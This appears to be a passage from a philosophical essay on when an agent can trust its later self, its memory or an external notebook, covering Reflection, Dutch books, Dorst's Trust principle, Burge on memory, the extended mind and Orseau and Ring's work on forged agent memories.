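D can also be zero for an agent that expects to make mistakes, if it thinks they are equally likely in either direction. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a "Rational Joe" who sometimes misjudges his evidence but has no reason to expect to overestimate it more than he underestimates it. He obeys Reflection, but Briggs points out that an agent like this may do so only because it knows too little about its own failings.

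### Is nearly certain good enough?

Briggs argues that an agent that is nearly certain it will update well should come close to obeying Reflection. Each difference in the formula for D is at most 1, so if the chance of bad updating *given that the later credence is r* is 2%, D is at most 0.02. The italicized condition matters because bad updating may be rare overall but still account for most of the cases in which the agent ends up with a particular credence.

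The drug LSQ shows how large the effect can be. In one of Briggs's versions, it makes people believe that God has come down from the clouds and announced that they can fly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this will really happen. If it does, a credence of 0.99 that you can fly would be justified. Otherwise the right credence is 0.001. If you learn that your later credence will be 0.99, what should your credence be now?

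| Chance of taking the drug | Credence in flying, given a later credence of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |

If you have a 1% chance of taking the drug, you are 99% certain that you will update well, but the credence in the second row is still 0.9 lower than Reflection requires. This is because the drug is ten times as likely as the miracle, so it better explains such an odd belief.

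A small chance of bad updating has little effect on the expected later credence. If the total chance is 1%, today's credence and the expected later credence differ by at most 0.01. In the drug case, today's credence in flying is about 0.002 and the expected later credence is about 0.012. An agent that is nearly sure its later self will update well can therefore rely on that self on average, but should be suspicious of surprising conclusions.

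### Suspecting a mistake and making one

Briggs argues that van Fraassen's bets reveal *self-doubt*, which is different from incoherence. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because those beliefs can't both be true, but someone who believes "I believe both A and not-A" only doubts themselves, and may have good evidence for that belief.

Briggs tests for incoherence by taking the bets the agent actually accepts and asking how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the agent has different credences. If they lose in every world, the agent is incoherent. Suppose Tuesday's credence in the parcel's arrival is actually 0.2. The agent has made only bets 1 and 2, and loses $10. In a world where Tuesday's credence is 0.9 and the parcel doesn't arrive, those two bets win $80. The agent would also have made bet 3 in that world, but the test excludes it because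 the agent didn't actually make it. Since the bets the agent made don't lose in every world, they are a sign only of self-doubt, not incoherence.

The bets against an agent that doesn't condition are different, because the third bet depends on what the agent learns rather than on what it comes to believe. Briggs follows David Lewis in assuming that the agent cannot mistake its evidence. So if the agent learns B, we need to consider only worlds where B is true, and the bets together lose money in all of them.

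Much depends on that assumption, because without it B could be true without the agent having learned it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion but rejects assumptions of infallibility. It argues that without them, a coherent agent that conditions but violates Reflection doesn't face a sure loss, while an agent with a different updating rule still does. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* counts agents as incoherent only if their bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for Reflection also fails by this standard, but the paper leaves open whether any such argument for conditioning succeeds. The case against van Fraassen's argument for Reflection is therefore stronger than the case for keeping the parallel argument for conditioning.

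A person who expects somebody to slip LSQ into their food does nothing wrong by discounting the beliefs they will have afterward. Choosing to take the drug is different, because it means choosing to update badly.

It can be reasonable to doubt one's present reasoning as well. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007), Christensen imagines proving a theorem T after having coffee with a friend. His palms sweat as he checks the proof several times. A colleague then tells him that the friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee that causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it. The victims notice nothing except sweaty palms. He might argue that his proof of T also proves that he didn't reach a false conclusion about T. But a victim of the drug could argue the same way, and even someone immune to it would be unreasonable to ignore the warning.

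Christensen concludes that the ideal of coherence conflicts with the ideal of allowing for one's own mistakes. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including T, but a thinker who might have made a mistake shouldn't be certain of T. Even a slight doubt, such as one based on past errors in balancing a chequebook, creates this conflict. So an agent can't avoid the trouble with later selves by proving everything today, unless it is entitled to be certain that its checking is perfect.

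### Trusting evidence you can't fully read

An agent may also respond properly to its evidence without being sure what the evidence supports. *Evidence* (Dorst 2016) describes three engineers who have the same complicated data about a plane. Hiedi's credence that the plane is safe is 0.9 and Lois's is 0.5. Mil is inclined to agree with Lois, but Hiedi is more of an expert, so Mil settles on 0.7. Mil then learns that 0.7 was exactly the right credence given their data. Reflection, applied to the credence that the evidence supports, requires her to stay at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi, whose opinion had raised her credence, got it wrong, so her credence should now fall to 0.6.

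Dov Samet proved that the conflict is general. In any finite model where Reflection always holds, the agent must be certain that it is never unsure what its evidence supports. Adam Elga suggested that Mil should defer to the right credences after updating them on the information that they are the right ones. This rule gives Mil a credence of 0.6 that the plane is safe, but Dorst shows that it also permits evidence that is always misleading.

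In one example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of twelve positions, and after a glimpse you can tell where it is to within one position. If the hand points to 2, your evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, so it supports a credence of 2/3 that the position is odd. If the hand points to 3, your evidence supports a credence of 2/3 that the position is even. Your evidence always favours the wrong answer, but the example still satisfies Elga's rule, because if you knew exactly which positions your evidence leaves open, you would also know that the hand is at the middle one.

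Dorst's alternative, *Trust*, uses "at least" where Reflection uses "exactly". In its simplest form, with P₁ as the credence that the later evidence supports, it says that

> P₀(A | P₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the evidence makes A at least 70% likely, then A is at least 70% likely. Applying this to not-A gives the matching rule for low credences. The full version also requires both rules to hold under any further supposition.

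The simplest form of Trust leaves room for Mil's uncertainty. Suppose the right credence in A is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and that the probability of A is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 respectively. Reflection fails at 0.7, where the probability of A is only 0.6. But given that the right credence is at least 0.7, the probability of A is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75, so the simple form of Trust holds at that threshold. It also holds at every other threshold. In the clock case, the simple form fails because the hand is at an even position whenever the evidence supports at least 2/3 for "odd".

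### When free information is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good argued that free evidence should improve a person's decisions on average. Suppose an agent is expecting a parcel on Friday. Staying at home gains 10 units if the parcel arrives and loses 10 if it doesn't, while going out is worth 0. If the agent doesn't look up where the parcel is, its credence that the parcel will arrive is 0.55, and staying at home has an expected value of 1. If it does look, half the time its credence will rise to 0.9 and staying at home will be worth 8, and half the time its credence will fall and it will go out. The expected value is then 4, so the information is worth 3 units.

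We can use a bet to show why this depends on Trust. Suppose that P₀(A | P₁(A) ≥ t) is less than t for some t, and consider a bet that wins 1 − t if A is true and loses t if it is false. Tuesday's self will accept the bet whenever its credence in A is at least t. Monday's self expects to lose money on average in those cases, so it would prefer Tuesday's self not to have the choice. Dorst argues that Trust holds exactly when evidence has the value Good claimed for it.

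An agent can still benefit from a later self that it doesn't trust in this sense. The optimistic Tuesday self from the Dutch book has a credence of 0.9 when only 0.7 is warranted. If Tuesday's self stays at home because of that credence, Monday's self expects a gain of 4. At the stakes for the sorting program, a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, Tuesday's self would expect to gain 5 by acting, but Monday's self would expect it to lose 5. So Monday's self can leave the first decision to Tuesday's self but should keep the second. If the agent doesn't know in advance which decisions its later self will face, it needs to be able to trust that self.

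### A paradox for weak deference

Even Trust is too strong if A can be about the credence itself. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, starts from a consequence of it that is very hard to reject. Let Cr be the ideally rational credence. Then

> Cr(A and "Cr(A) = 0") = 0.

In other words, it is never rational to give any credence to "A is true, but the rational credence in A is zero". Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0":

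1. By the principle, Cr(L and "Cr(L) = 0") = 0.
2. "Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so Cr(L and L) = 0.
3. So Cr(L) = 0.
4. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
5. A sentence that we have proved has a rational credence above 0, which contradicts line 3.

Many treatments of the ordinary liar paradox ("this sentence is false") give up a logical rule such as proof by contradiction, but the argument above doesn't use any such rule. Schechter considers five responses: rejecting the principle, accepting the contradiction, denying that L has a rational credence, giving up an assumption about credences, or denying that "L and L" is equivalent to L. He thinks each has a serious drawback.

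The construction of Christiano and others suggests how an agent could give up line 5's assumption about credences. Such an agent would give L a credence of 0, as the principle requires. But it would be certain that this credence is a positive infinitesimal, so it would reject line 3 and never reach line 4. As with the sentence R, the agent obeys a rule that it cannot be sure it obeys. Schechter would probably not be satisfied, because he thinks that people who accept such principles regard them as something like conceptual truths and should be willing to use them in proofs.

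### Deferring to an earlier self

If the later self is worse informed, it may make sense for it to defer to the earlier one. Spohn generalises Reflection to say that you should adopt whichever credences you consider superior, whether they are your own or those of an earlier or later self. Suppose you are sure today that your dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, but you know that tomorrow you will be confused and think it is on Wednesday. You should stick with Tuesday today, and go back to it tomorrow if you realise that you are confused and learn what you believed today. Spohn sees this as the principle behind archives, museums and writing.

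A reasoner can't defer both forwards and backwards across the same change in its beliefs. If Monday's self defers to Tuesday's, Tuesday's defers to Monday's, and each knows its own credences, then their credences must already be the same. Deferring backwards also has to exclude claims about Tuesday's own credences. Otherwise Monday's self would have to know exactly what its muddled later self was going to believe.

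Spohn lets the agent judge which belief state is superior, and argues that one always is. If you thought a change in your beliefs would be neither an improvement nor a loss, it would seem arbitrary, and that alone would be a reason to resist it. This is plausible for a single change, but many changes are mixed. You might learn that you have a meeting with the president on Friday and at the same moment forget that you promised to meet the vice president. Spohn treats this as two changes, one good and one bad.

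He has no general rule for an agent that first forgets something and then learns something else. It can't defer to its final state, which lacks what it forgot, or to its first state, which lacks what it learned. It would need to know what it would have believed if it had learned the new fact without forgetting the old one. The agent with the notebook is normally in this situation, since it forgets its arguments on Monday and receives new evidence on Tuesday. Distorted Reflection gives Monday's self a figure for such cases, but Spohn objects that it treats forgetting and learning together before we understand either separately.

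### Conditions for deference

An agent is justified in setting its credence in A by that of its later self, without any correction, if the following conditions hold:

- The later self learns only truths. Otherwise it can reason perfectly from a false starting point, like someone who hears a voice from the clouds because of LSQ. A false line in a notebook can have the same effect.
- The things it might learn exclude one another, and it can tell which it has learned. Otherwise its evidence may point the wrong way every time, as with the clock.
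- It keeps the relevant information that the earlier self had. Otherwise it may fall back on general statistics, as in the spaghetti case.
- It has no reason to doubt its accurate memories. Otherwise it may lose knowledge without forgetting anything, as on the way to Shangri-La.
- It conditions on what it learns. Otherwise the earlier self has to subtract D, as with Persi.
- The earlier self knows its own conditional credences and what its evidence supports. Otherwise, finding out which credence is right may itself be a reason to change it, as it was for Mil.
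- The earlier self is certain of all this. If it is only nearly certain, it can defer on average, but a surprising later credence may be more likely to come from a mistake than from good evidence.
- A is not about the credence that the agent would be deferring to. Otherwise, sentences like L and K can make deference impossible even if the later self never makes a mistake.

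## When is a claim stored outside the agent good evidence?

An agent that relies on everything in its external store needs the soundness schema for that store, "if the store contains φ, then φ". This can lead to a contradiction even if the agent's earlier self never made a mistake and the store preserves every word, because some sentences are about the store itself.

### A sentence about the notebook

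If the agent can describe the store's contents by the numbers of sentences, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not in the store". An agent that accepts the schema can reason as follows:

1. Suppose D is in the store.
2. By the schema, D is true.
3. D is equivalent to "D is not in the store", which contradicts line 1.
4. So D is not in the store.
5. This is equivalent to D, so I have proved D.

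D is true as long as nobody writes it down, and an agent that proves D but keeps it out of its notebook can go on trusting the notebook. But an agent that records everything it proves will write down D, see it on the page and conclude that D is false. It has then proved both D and its negation.

The argument resembles the one about Q, except that the habit of recording everything replaces necessitation. It needs neither of the other two derivability conditions, so it doesn't matter that a notebook containing φ and φ → ψ may not contain ψ. Trusting the notebook only to a high degree doesn't help either. D is false whenever it is in the store, so the agent's credence in D given that the store contains D has to be 0, no matter how careful the writer is or how good the paper is.

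The contradiction disappears if the agent trusts only a dated record. Let D₁₂ be equivalent to "D₁₂ is not in the store at noon". At one o'clock, the agent accepts the schema "if the store contained φ at noon, then φ". It proves D₁₂ by the same five lines and writes it down. The store now contains D₁₂, but it didn't at noon, so D₁₂ is still true.

This works only because noon has passed. An agent that accepts the noon schema at eleven will then prove D₁₂ and write it down, and the line will still be there at noon. After noon, nothing the agent proves can change what the notebook contained at noon, so necessitation fails and the argument stops at line 5. At two o'clock the agent can accept a new schema for the store as it was at one, but the schemas it accepts never cover its most recent entries.

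A finished record has other advantages over an open future. It contains a fixed, finite number of lines, so the agent can check them for sentences like D₁₂ that a careless or mischievous writer put there before noon. The agent can also replace the whole schema with one long sentence that joins the lines with "and", which avoids the trouble with defining truth. The record also has a first line, so if the agent has only trusted what was already in the notebook, it can trace each conclusion back to lines it wrote without the notebook's help. The button agents could never do this, since each relied on a reason further in the future.

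### The arithmetic of an honest mistake

Most lines in a notebook are not about the notebook, and the usual worry is that they are simply wrong. Suppose the writer reaches the right verdict on 98% of claims, and the record of a verdict flips with probability 1%, from "φ holds" to "φ fails" or the other way round. Suppose also that both rates are the same whether φ is true or false. The agent opens the notebook and finds "φ holds". This can happen in two ways:

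| | Probability if φ is true | Probability if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict was "holds" and the record is intact | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 | 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 |
| The verdict was "fails" and the record flipped | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 |
| Total | 0.9704 | 0.0296 |

The line is about 33 times as likely if φ is true as if it is false, so finding it multiplies the odds on φ by 33. If the agent's credence in φ was 0.5 before it looked, it should rise to about 0.97. If it was 0.01, it should rise to only about 0.25. This is because, if 100 of 10,000 claims are true, the notebook will contain "holds" for about 97 of the true ones and about 293 of the 9,900 false ones.

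At the original stakes for the sorting program (a gain of 10 or a loss of 40), the agent should install the program only if its credence in φ is above 0.8. With this notebook, that requires a prior credence of at least about 0.11. To decide whether to act on a note, the agent therefore needs some idea of how often programs of this kind are correct, as well as knowing that its notes are 97% reliable.

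When the claim is improbable, even a very good notebook leaves a lot of doubt. With a prior of 0.01, the final credence is only 0.25. It would rise to 0.33 if the record never flipped, or to 0.5 if the writer were infallible but the record still flipped at the original rate.

A low prior is not always so damaging, because the calculation assumes that there is only one way to be wrong. Suppose instead that the notebook gives the value of a sum, that 1,000 values were equally likely beforehand, and that 2% of such entries are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the 999 other values. Reading the entry should raise the agent's credence in the recorded value from 0.001 to 0.98. A mistake could have produced any of 999 values, so it was very unlikely to produce this one. This is why we can believe an address or a telephone number that we would never have guessed.

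### Copies

Suppose the agent's prior is 0.01 and it finds two notes reading "φ holds". If two writers reached their verdicts separately and kept separate records, each note multiplies the odds by 33, and the agent's credence should rise to about 0.92. If the notes are two copies of one writer's verdict, it should rise only to 0.33. The second copy protects against a flipped record, but both copies repeat any mistake the writer made. A thousand more copies would make almost no difference, because even a perfect record of the writer's verdict would raise the credence only to 0.33.

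An agent can copy a stored claim without noticing. Suppose it reads "φ holds" on Tuesday, mentions φ in a summary on Wednesday, and finds both lines on Thursday. If it counts them as independent evidence, its credence in φ goes from 0.25 to 0.92, although it has learned nothing since Tuesday.

Mathematicians face the same problem when they use a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Horsten (2024) mentions in the draft book *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* that they run the program repeatedly and on several machines, and also write several programs to check the same case. Repeating the run on different machines guards against a faulty machine, but any error in the program will recur in every run. A separately written program is a more independent check, unless both programmers misunderstood the problem in the same way.

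### What goes missing with the reasons

The agent needs to know where each recorded claim came from to tell whether it is independent evidence or a copy, and a bare conclusion doesn't show this. Suppose the agent's credence in φ was 0.5 until it saw a test that favoured φ by nine to one. It wrote down "φ, credence 0.9" and forgot the test. Months later it finds a report of a test that favours φ by nine to one. Its credence should rise to about 0.99 if this is a new test but stay at 0.9 if it is the old one, and the agent can't tell which from its note.

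The loss is worse when something turns out to be false. If the agent learns that a lemma it used last year was wrong, it will want to withdraw everything that depended on the lemma. If it stored only the conclusions, it has to doubt all of last year's lines a little or keep some false ones. It also can't tell whether φ still holds after a small change to the program, though the argument for φ might have made this obvious.

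Keeping the whole proof would solve these problems, but a short note of where the claim came from would often be enough. A line such as "φ, from lemma 12 and the March test" doesn't prove φ, but the agent can use it to see what to withdraw and what it has already counted.

### Does memory preserve a justification?

All this treats a note as evidence, to be weighed like a thermometer reading. People don't seem to treat their own memories this way. Someone who remembers a lemma just uses it, and Burge (1993) argues in *Content Preservation* that they are right to. He starts from René Descartes's remark that in a long deduction we no longer see all the intermediate links and only remember having gone through them. Burge holds that we can still know the conclusion *a priori*, meaning that its justification doesn't rest on sense experience.

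Horsten illustrates the dispute with Patricia, who proved φ last year, has forgotten how, and now uses φ to prove ψ. Roderick Chisholm argued that her reasons for ψ must include "I remember that I proved φ". To check that, she would need empirical evidence, such as a diary entry, so her knowledge of ψ would be empirical too. Burge replies that her premise is φ itself, not the sentence about her memory, and that memory preserves whatever justification she had for φ when she proved it. He adds that all reasoning takes time and so relies on memory. If the risk of forgetting meant an argument needed a premise about memory, every argument would need one.

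Burge calls Patricia's right to use φ an *entitlement*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that, unlike a justification, which requires having reasons for a belief, an entitlement lets a person rely on a source without having reasons to, or even being able to understand why they may. The source must still be reliable, and the person must check it if there is evidence that it is malfunctioning.

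If Burge is right, the agent can use a remembered lemma on Tuesday without first establishing the soundness schema for its memory. But this entitlement isn't a probability, and the agent needs to know how likely φ is to choose between using it and redoing the proof. The two views give different probabilities. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) describes Burge as claiming that the force of a preserved belief doesn't depend on how reliable the preserving process is. With a prior of 0.5 and a writer who is right 98% of the time, Monday's self has a credence of 0.98. If we apply Burge's claim to credences, Tuesday's self should inherit the 0.98. If the record is evidence, Tuesday's self should allow for the chance that the record was flipped and settle on 0.97. The gap is tiny here, but such gaps can add up over many steps.

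Burge's view is also unlikely to cover notebooks. In 1993 he thought that other people's words could pass on a priori knowledge just as memory does, because hearing the words only triggers our understanding of them. He later withdrew this and now holds that knowledge we get from what others tell us is always empirical, if only barely. An agent has to read its notebook with its eyes or a sensor, so the notebook is presumably like other people's words rather than like memory.

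Burge kept his *Acceptance Principle*, that we are entitled to accept a claim that we understand and that somebody presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker called it a "charter for gullibility" and argued that adults always know something about how likely a speaker is to tell the truth. Burge answered that small children have no such knowledge and couldn't acquire it without believing people first. Both points apply to an agent with a notebook. If it knows its error rates, it should use them, and a prior of 0.01 is a strong reason not to accept a line at face value. But it must have relied on some memory or record to work out those rates.

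### Objections to preservation

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, offer a test of whether a perception is part of a person's justification or only a trigger, which is whether the justification would survive learning that the perception was a hallucination. If you followed a proof of Pythagoras's theorem with the help of a diagram and then learned that you hallucinated the diagram, the proof is as good as ever. If Mary told you that there is a stop sign on the corner and you then learned that you hallucinated Mary, you have no reason left to believe in the stop sign. A stored line reading "φ holds" is like Mary's remark. A written proof is more like the diagram, because an agent that has followed every step has a proof even if the page was actually blank.

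Christensen and Kornblith object to Burge's account of memory with the example of Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. She may have proved it, or she may have taken another student's word for it after deciding that he wasn't lying. If relying on memory is enough to make her belief a priori, then her belief that George Washington was president is also a priori, because she holds it in the same way. If it instead depends on how she first learned the theorem, then two people with the same beliefs, reasons and memories today could differ in how their beliefs are justified, because of something neither can recall. Christensen and Kornblith admit that some philosophers will accept this. It is harder to accept for an agent that has to decide what to do, because it can't act on a difference it can't detect.

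Christensen and Kornblith also object that memory doesn't work like a hall of records. Psychologists have found that people reconstruct what they remember, and that their other beliefs influence what they take in, keep and recall. In their example, Sophie and Sam both remember, correctly, that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and both have forgotten where they learned it. Sophie retains the fact because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course. Sam retains it because it fits with a book in which a crackpot claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb. The book doesn't mention who reached America first, but Sam would have forgotten the fact without it. They conclude that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not.

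The general point about reconstruction is hard to avoid, even if many people will hesitate over Sam, who learned the fact for good reasons and has it right. *Is Memory Preservation?* similarly agrees that we may reason from a memory without premises about memory, but denies that this is because memory simply preserves what we once thought. A notebook fits Burge's description better than a brain does, because how long a line lasts doesn't depend on whether it fits the owner's opinions. But an agent that recopies only the lines that still seem plausible will end up like Sam.

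### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs can be stored in a notebook as well as in memory. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe Inga, who wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Gertler distinguishes this from the claim that a device such as a pocket calculator can be part of a person's thinking, and considers the claim about beliefs more contentious.

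Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, which they think takes "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, so we shouldn't explain Otto's by his beliefs about his notebook.

They consider several objections. Someone could steal the notebook, but Inga could get drunk, or a surgeon could interfere with her brain. Otto can't read in the dark or in the shower, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. Otto has to look at his notebook, but a film robot whose memories appear as text in its field of view still has memories. Clark and Chalmers then list the features that make Otto's case convincing:

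- He rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he reads.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

"The Extended Mind" leaves open whether a belief requires that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past. Without this requirement, a line that somebody else slipped into Otto's notebook could count as his belief.

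Even if the argument shows that the notebook's contents are the agent's beliefs, it doesn't show that they are likely to be true. Twin Otto, who once wrote down the wrong address, believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks there. Oddly, the argument also implies that the more carefully an agent treats its notebook, the less the notebook is part of its mind, because an agent that weighs each line against its prior doesn't automatically endorse what it reads. And if a line is already one of the agent's beliefs, reading it can't also be new evidence for that belief, because the agent would be counting one judgment twice.

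The extra step that Clark and Chalmers leave out becomes necessary when a stored claim turns out to be wrong. When Twin Otto finds no museum on 51st Street, he needs to ask how the wrong address got into the notebook and which other entries might be wrong for the same reason. Inga would have to ask the same about her memory.

### From relying on a store to believing it is sound

Horsten connects Burge's account of memory with the soundness schema. His example is a mathematician who believes what Peano arithmetic proves and has never wondered whether it is consistent. First she notices that she is disposed to believe whatever it proves. Then she asks what would happen if she derived a contradiction, and realises that she would have to give up her commitment to the theory. She can now either believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent or accept the theory with reservations, but it would be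 irrational to accept it fully and remain undecided about its consistency. If she comes to believe that it is consistent, she can then express this belief as an arithmetical sentence.

The mathematician hasn't proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic from anything more basic, but Horsten claims that she is still entitled to believe it, as Patricia is entitled to use φ. Horsten's 2021 article *On Reflection* likewise argues that a person can gain warranted belief in new mathematical principles this way without justifying them. Unlike Patricia, whose memory returns a belief she already had, the mathematician gains a new one. Horsten thinks that similar reflection can support instances of the soundness schema. But when the theory can neither prove nor refute φ, the mathematician has to ask whether she might prove φ even though it is false, and to understand that question she needs at least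 the beginnings of a concept of truth.

An agent that has used a notebook for years can ask the same question about it: might the notebook contain φ even though φ is false? For Peano arithmetic, most mathematicians would say no. For the notebook whose writer is right 98% of the time and whose lines each have a 1% chance of being flipped, the answer is yes. About 3 lines in 100 are false if half the claims the writer considers are true. So the agent should accept the notebook with reservations. It can give each line a credence of 0.97 and still be nearly certain that the schema fails for some line. If the errors are independent, a notebook of 100 lines has only about a 5% chance of being entirely correct, and ten lines used as premises in an argument have a 74% chance of all being true, which is no longer enough to justify installing the program.

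Reflection also can't justify trust that was unjustified to begin with. Horsten imagines someone who bases their beliefs on a guru's teachings simply because they assume he is holy. When they notice how much they rely on him, they may come to believe that he is reliable, but they aren't entitled to. Similarly, an agent that finds a notebook of unknown origin and gets used to consulting it isn't thereby entitled to believe that the notebook is reliable.

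Such an agent can at least check a random sample, redoing 100 arguments instead of all of them. If 3% of the lines were false, 100 lines picked at random would all be true only about 5% of the time, so finding no errors is good evidence that the rate is below 3%. This assumes that the errors are distributed by chance, and not placed where somebody expects the agent not to look.

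## What must be assumed about tampering?

So far the notebook's lines have gone wrong only by chance. The writer made a mistake or a record flipped, and neither was more likely to affect an important line than a trivial one. But a tamperer can read the notebook first, work out which line the agent is about to act on, and change only that one.

Suppose the notebook is right about 97% of the time, as before, but there is also a 5% chance that someone has overwritten the line to read "φ holds", whether or not φ is true. The agent then finds this line with probability 0.95 × 0.9704 + 0.05 = 0.972 if φ is true, and with probability 0.95 × 0.0296 + 0.05 = 0.078 if φ is false. Finding the line multiplies the odds on φ by about 12, compared with about 33 if there were no chance of tampering.

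| Credence before reading | After reading, no tampering | After reading, 5% chance of overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A more careful writer would hardly help. Even if the writer never made a mistake and the record never flipped, the agent would still find "φ holds" 5% of the time when φ was false. Finding that line would then multiply the odds of φ by at most 20, which would raise a prior of 0.01 to only 0.17.

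Tampering also undermines the reason for believing an improbable address or telephone number, because that reason assumed errors were random and so unlikely to produce any particular wrong value. In the example of the sum with 1,000 possible values, this assumption let the agent give the recorded value a credence of 0.98. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has replaced the entry with 417, because that answer would suit them. If the agent knows this, its credence in the entry should be only about 0.02 when it reads 417, but still 0.98 when it reads any other number. If it has no idea which value the tamperer would prefer, its credence should be about 0.93 whatever it reads.

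Assuming a fixed figure of 5% is itself optimistic, because a tamperer's choices, unlike honest errors, depend on what the agent plans to do with a line. If the agent installs any program that the notebook records as correct, someone who would profit from a faulty program has a reason to add it to the notebook. If the agent redoes the proof only when the possible loss is above 100 units, the tamperer can pick a program that would lose it 99. The notebook's past accuracy is therefore a poor guide, especially if nobody had much to gain from changing it until now. Checking a random sample doesn't help much either. If someone has altered one line in 1,000, a sample of 100 lines will miss it 90% of the time.

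### Can an agent detect a forged memory?

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies an agent with unlimited computing power whose memory can be tampered with. The agent considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Agents of this kind normally have a perfect record of their past actions and observations, but here the environment writes the record. After each action, the environment gives the agent a complete history, which the agent treats as genuine even though it may be forged. The history is *true* if it has one entry for every step so far and each version extends the previous one without changing it. Otherwise it is *counterfeit*.

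A deterministic agent can test its history by working out what it would have done at each point. If the record has it turning left where it would have turned right, the record is counterfeit. But an environment can pass this test and still change the memory as often as it likes:

1. Let the history grow by four entries in the normal way.
2. Delete the last two, and change the observation in what is now the last entry.
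3. Repeat.

Every recorded action is still the one the agent would have chosen, because each action depends only on the entries before it, and the forged observation comes after the last action. After 100 rounds, at least 400 steps have passed, but the agent remembers only 200 and believes nothing unusual has happened. The environment can also interrogate the agent this way, by showing it an observation, noting the response, deleting the exchange and trying a different observation.

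A reliable clock would reveal the missing entries, so Orseau and Ring also consider agents that know how many steps have passed. Here they offer arguments rather than proofs. An agent that only wants to predict its observations will eventually settle into behaviour that a program can calculate, both in a world where every observation is 0 and in one where every observation is 1. From then on, the environment can write out a full history of either world, with the right actions in it, and switch between the two at every step. The same argument applies to an agent that seeks rewards, since it stops exploring in some environments.

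An agent that seeks knowledge seems harder to fool. To tell all environments apart, it has to keep acting in ways the environment can't predict, so the environment can't keep forging memories that contain the right actions. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment could change this agent's memory only finitely many times without being detected. They admit that their argument has a gap, because the environment might be able to turn a real history into a false one by some simple transformation, without predicting anything.

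The agent can try to protect its memory by encrypting it only if it can write to that memory, and many of the environments it has to consider don't allow this.

### When it pays to act at random

A deterministic agent is also vulnerable because it does the same thing whenever it has the same memory. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that exploits this. It gives the agent the same memory at steps 2 and 3, and keeps doing so for as long as the agent repeats the action it took at step 2. Repeating that action earns no reward, while any other action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent repeats itself forever and gets nothing. An agent that chooses at random among n actions avoids the bad one with probability 1 − 1/n, which is also its average reward. (The published proof gives the average as 1/n, which agrees with the environment's rule only when n is 2.) With ten actions the random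 agent averages 0.9, and with more actions the gap between the two agents approaches 1, the largest possible.

The agent needs a source of chance that the environment doesn't reset, such as a coin. A pseudo-random number generator won't work if its state is stored in the memory that the environment resets, because it will produce the same number after each reset. The example is contrived, and it doesn't suggest that an agent should toss a coin to decide whether to install a sorting program. But it shows that even unlimited computing power can't make up for a memory that somebody else controls.

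### How probable is this memory?

An agent that knows its memory may be forged can ask which environments would have given it the memory it has. It doesn't know how many steps have passed, so it has to consider all of them. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose that the probability of finding oneself with memory m is

> P(m) = Σ w_q × (total of γₜ over the steps t at which q produces m) / Γ,

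where the sum covers every environment q. The prior w_q is higher for simpler environments, γₜ is a weight for step t, and Γ is the total of all the weights.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. One environment produces m at every step, so the fraction in the formula is 1. Another works through all possible memories in turn and reaches m at step 10, so its fraction is 1/1,024. If both environments have the same prior, an agent that finds m in its memory should think the first is 1,024 times as likely as the second.

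The agent's own actions make this harder. To choose an action now, it has to predict what it will do at the next step. But it won't know its past then, so it will have to consider every past that could have led there, including what it would have done in each. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, as if the agent had acted at random.

This can make the agent very suspicious. If its memory is a random-looking string of 20 zeros and ones, the environment may have accurately recorded its last 20 actions, or it may have the string built in and produce it whatever the agent does. With the weights above, the second explanation is at least a million times as probable. Both have to account for the particular string, but accurate recording produces it only at step 20, which has a weight of about one in a million. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce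 the difference, but they can't all be equal because there are infinitely many steps. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no single correct way to choose them. An agent that wants a figure like 5% for the chance of tampering will have to get it from what it knows about who has access to its notebook.

### A small memory that can check a large one

An agent is much better off if even a tiny part of its memory is safe from tampering. Manuel Blum and others posed the problem of *memory checking* in 1991. A user keeps a large file on a server that may do anything to it, and has only a small memory that nobody else can alter. A checker sits between the user and the server. In *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues require the checker, with high probability, either to return what the user last stored or to report a fault.

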